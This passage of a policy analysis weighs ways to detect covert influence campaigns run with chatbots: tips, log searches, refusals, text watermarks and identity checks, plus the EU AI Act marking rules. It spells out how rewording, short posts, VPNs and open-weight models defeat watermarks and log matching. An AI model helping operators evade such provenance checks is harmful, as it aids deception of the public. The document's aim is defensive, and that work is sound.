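| 4 | Looking up suspect posts in output logs | The customer behind an article | Rewording of short posts, and deleted logs | A record of what everybody wrote |
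| 5 | Refusing requests | Openly abusive requests | Harmless-looking requests, and other models | Honest people lose help |
| 6 | Watermarks | Long AI text that nobody rewrote | Rewording, short posts and unmarked models | Suspicion of honest AI users |
| 7 | Identity checks on everybody | People without usable documents | Hired staff and registered firms | All users lose anonymity |

Tips come first because a reported account is far more likely to belong to an operator than one picked at random, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If one tip in three is right, a reported account starts at 33%, and a single independent signal of the same strength as before raises that to 98%.

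Searching comes close behind, since it can find operations that nobody has reported, as Anthropic's own monitoring did in most of its September 2026 cases. Anthropic describes its investigations team as a safety net for harms that its routine detection misses. Such a search could look for patterns like those in "Tech and Tariffs", the second Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report. Its users often requested a set number of short comments in a colloquial tone, and one called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

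One company's findings can help another detect an operation, as when OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to the operator in Kenya. An AI company could also send suspect comments to a platform and ask when the accounts that posted them were created. The dates would give it a second, independent signal, and it would not have to hand over any conversations.

Refusals work on requests that are abusive in themselves. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", for the "Bandwagon" users. But the same users also asked for comic strips about rising prices at a power grid operator's auctions, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. An American householder could ask for the same thing, and a model that refused the operators would have to refuse her too. Even a well-placed refusal may not stop a campaign, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister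 showed.

Identity checks rank last because hybrid operations employ people with genuine documents. The marketing company in the Philippines was a real firm, and the hired workers in Pakistan presumably had identity cards. Checks would also require the dissidents whom the operators harass to give their passports to an American company before using its chatbot. It makes more sense to check the 4,750 accounts that show two signals than all 500 million, although more than half of the people checked would still be innocent.

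### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word might be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which one the model uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that its watermark computes this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can recompute the choices and check whether the text follows them. The method can't mark a word when only one is right, as in a sum or the title of a book. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

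A simplified watermark shows how length and rewording affect detection. Suppose the key gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, effectively at random, based on that word and the four before it. When the alternatives are about equally good, the model prefers a word that scores 1. About 50% of the words in human text will score 1 by chance. Suppose 60% of the words in marked text do. The table shows how many standard deviations each text's score is from the level expected by chance, and how often a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would catch it.

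| Text | Distance from chance | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Comment of 20 words | 0.9 | About 8% |
| Post of 150 words | 2.4 | 55% |
| Article of 600 words | 4.9 | Over 99% |
| The same article with one word in 25 changed | 3.9 | 94% |
| The same article with every fifth word changed | 0 | 1%, the same as human text |

This agrees with Anthropic's description, in which light editing probably leaves some of the mark and a complete rewrite removes it. A platform that checked millions of posts would need a wrong-flag rate far below 1%. At one wrong flag in a million, the detector in this example would need texts of about 560 words to catch even half of the marked ones.

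Comments from one batch might still be detectable together. An operator who asks for 50 comments of 20 words in a single reply receives about 1,000 words of watermarked text, then posts them from 50 accounts. If a researcher has already grouped those accounts through coordination detection, she can test the comments as one text, leaving out the first four words of each because their scores depended on the end of the previous comment. The remaining 800 words lie 5.7 standard deviations from chance, more than the long article. In theory, then, coordination detection and watermarks work better together than either does alone, but a paid amplifier who rewords her comment removes most of the evidence it would have contributed.

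Even a certain detection shows only that somebody used the model. Anthropic states that nobody can trace the mark to a person, an organisation or a conversation, which protects privacy but makes watermarks nearly useless for attribution. Honest text can also carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could put an AI signature on releases that people had drafted. Anthropic later explained that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words for the mark to be detected, whereas a translation carries the full mark. An honest Moldovan who writes a post in Russian and has Claude translate it into Romanian would therefore publish marked text.

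AI companies differ in how much of their output they mark. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's marks apply worldwide, including when customers use Claude through the API or the large cloud firms. On some older Claude models, customers who change the settings that control randomness may get text without a reliable mark. OpenAI's marking is narrower, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). It covers text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers have to ask for it. An operator who connects through a VPN server outside the EU would presumably receive unmarked text.

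Error rates are also hard to find. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published neither false positive nor false negative rates, and argued that the mark catches honest users but misses people who deliberately evade it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

### Looking a post up in the logs

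Unlike a watermark, a log can show which account requested a text. The company stores what its model writes, or a condensed fingerprint of it, together with the account. When somebody submits a suspect post, software searches the log and returns any account whose output matches.

Rewording weakens this method about as much as it weakens a watermark, because both depend on short runs of unchanged words. Lightly edited articles will still match, but reworded comments mostly won't. The company would have to keep the full text to compare meanings instead.

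A large AI company could easily afford to store a searchable record of the text it generates. Software can reduce a run of five words to an eight-byte code. If 500 million accounts each received 500 words a day, the codes would take up about two terabytes a day. Privacy is a much bigger problem. The codes hide the text from somebody browsing the database, but anyone who has the database and a suspect sentence can find out which customer requested it. The same search that identifies a covert operator would identify a dissident who asked a chatbot to polish an anonymous attack on her government, and a state could try to force the company to run it.

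The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the EU's marking rules, makes logs and fingerprints optional. Companies that use them must store only outputs, delete them after a limited time and respect the protection of journalists' sources. They must also let users control what is logged and for how long. These conditions protect dissidents, but an influence operator would presumably choose the shortest storage period available, so a post that a journalist finds six months later may not match any remaining log or fingerprint.

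Companies could reduce the danger by refusing to look up single posts and searching the log only for groups of posts that already show signs of coordination. This policy would still let them help with a case like Moldova's, but nobody could use the log to unmask one anonymous critic. A court order could override the policy as long as the log exists.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Most of the marking duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI. Professional users of AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Companies that provide AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect.

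Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that the last duty applied immediately to systems that reached the market from 2 August, while an amendment gave older systems until 2 December. It now covers both. According to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same report notes that officials are still drafting common technical standards, and that Poland's enforcement office was the first national one to start work, on 28 October.

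The Code gives companies a recognised way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the prominent signatories. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duty and has to show that its own method is good enough.

Two limits on the duty matter for paid posting. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, which attributes the threshold to discussions with major providers about quality in short texts. Most social media comments are shorter than that, but a batch of 50 comments in one reply would not be. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* also reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude grammar correction and translation but include paraphrasing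 that changes meaning, style or structure. Having ChatGPT make a supplied text sound personal, as the Moldovan recruits were told to do, would fall under the duty if the result were long enough.

The duty to label public-interest text does not apply if someone has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An anonymous paid amplifier might read every word before posting, but nobody takes editorial responsibility for the page. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use, but being paid arguably rules that out. These rules will not deter an organiser in Moscow who already breaks more serious laws.

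Researchers may gain more from the Code's rules on detectors. Companies must give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers free access to them, with no limit on requests. Each company's detector currently finds only that company's marks. Signatories must make their systems work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

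Watermarking requirements vary outside Europe. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* notes that the United States has no federal watermarking rule, that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, and that China's rules go further than Europe's. Companies usually add a text watermark while the model is generating its answer, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

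### The data centre report and OpenAI's own interests

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI announced that Chinese accounts had used ChatGPT to criticise data centres. OpenAI had an interest in the subject, because it needs data centres and its president has backed a group that promotes them.

There is good evidence that the campaign was covert. OpenAI found that accounts on X that were probably fake had posted comments the users had requested in the voices of Americans. The comments were partly true and linked to genuine news stories about electricity demand. The campaign also targeted Chinese people living abroad. The users posed as immigrants, students and mothers in the United States and encouraged a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about American failures.

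OpenAI rated the activity 1 on the Breakout Scale, the lowest category. Most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement, and it said the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

OpenAI had a more direct interest in "Tech and Tariffs". It connected that campaign to X accounts whose owners claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says is false. The company was therefore investigating and publishing findings about accounts that had targeted it. The evidence is also weaker, because none of the accounts that complained about stolen data appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI based the link on reposts between the two groups and on one occasion when accounts from both quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours.

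PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* asked whether a campaign that achieved almost nothing mattered. It also warned that politicians who favour data centres were already blaming foreign interference for opposition to AI, and that reports like OpenAI's would reinforce that claim whatever they concluded. X's announcement in August made the concern more pressing, because it had the same theme and X's owner also needs data centres.

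OpenAI replied that the campaign was important because Chinese operators were testing messages against infrastructure that American technology depends on. It compared the case with a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian rare earths company, and two North American firms that were trying to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies. The comparison makes the motive more plausible, but it doesn't explain why a campaign with almost no audience deserved its own report. However, OpenAI has also reported on other operations with few readers, and most of the 30 it had exposed by October had nothing to do with its business.

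A fairer test is whether OpenAI would report a covert campaign in favour of data centres. None of its reports discussed here describes one. Journalists, not an AI company, found the more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. But those influencers may never have used ChatGPT for the work, so OpenAI may have had nothing to find. The public record can't settle the question, because companies choose which of their cases to release. Until that changes, it is reasonable to accept the finding that the accounts were covert and to treat the claim about their importance as the argument of an interested party.

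### Lawful political speech

In the screening example, the company flags about 500,000 innocent people because of what they wrote about politics. Even if it bans none of them, its staff or software will have read their drafts, which may include a letter resigning from a political party or criticism of an employer. People who expect this may stop asking for help with such writing. American rules on government censorship don't limit private companies, so users' protection depends mostly on the company's own policy and on privacy law.

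The companies say they look for deception rather than opinions. OpenAI objected to the "Bandwagon" operators' attempt to "covertly insert themselves into an ongoing American debate", not to their criticism of data centres. Anthropic does not ban accounts on the basis of a Clio group alone.

These answers are good when an investigation starts from a tip or from posts already published under false names. They are much weaker for a general search of political conversations, because a company can't tell whether a customer is concealing anything until someone examines the account. This is another reason to prioritize tips over screening. A company that searches broadly could start with only summaries and let staff open a conversation only once two independent signals point to the same account.

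The EU's Code states that its passage on logs creates no general commitment to monitor or keep prompts. But Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office told companies in July that analysing how people use a model can be part of the safety monitoring expected after its release. A regulator who encourages companies to watch for serious risks may in practice also encourage them to read more political speech.

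### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can check some of what the companies publish. They can visit the domains that Anthropic listed from the French advertising agency's network, or look for the posts shown in OpenAI's screenshots, if the platform hasn't removed them. They can't see the prompts, the customers a company banned by mistake or the operations it chose not to describe.

AI companies could share the evidence behind a report with outside researchers, as platforms once did with the Stanford Internet Observatory. This could include the relevant prompts, their times and the matching posts, with personal details removed. The best cases to start with would be those in which the company has a stake, such as the one about data centres. Operators can learn from a detailed file how the company found them, so researchers would have to keep some of it confidential.

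A company could show how it selects the cases it publishes by also releasing a yearly count of all the influence operations it banned, by country and by the cause they promoted. Readers could then compare the published cases with the rest. The count would take little work to produce and reveal almost nothing about individual customers.

Measuring how often a company bans people wrongly requires an independent auditor with access to the accounts. If the auditor reads a random sample of 300 banned accounts and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bans were wrong. She should also sample accounts that the company flagged but did not ban, to estimate how many innocent people's conversations its staff opened. The audit would intrude further on users' privacy, but 300 accounts are few compared with the number a broad search exposes.

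Researchers can already test the watermark detectors with only the access that the Code promises. Text written before 2020 can't contain a Claude watermark, so a researcher who submits 3,000 such texts and gets no positive results will know with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate for that kind of text is below 0.1%. She should use long articles and short posts in several languages, because the rate could differ between them. To measure how often the detector misses marked text, she can generate posts with Claude, have people reword them as the Moldovan recruits did, and count how many the detector still finds.
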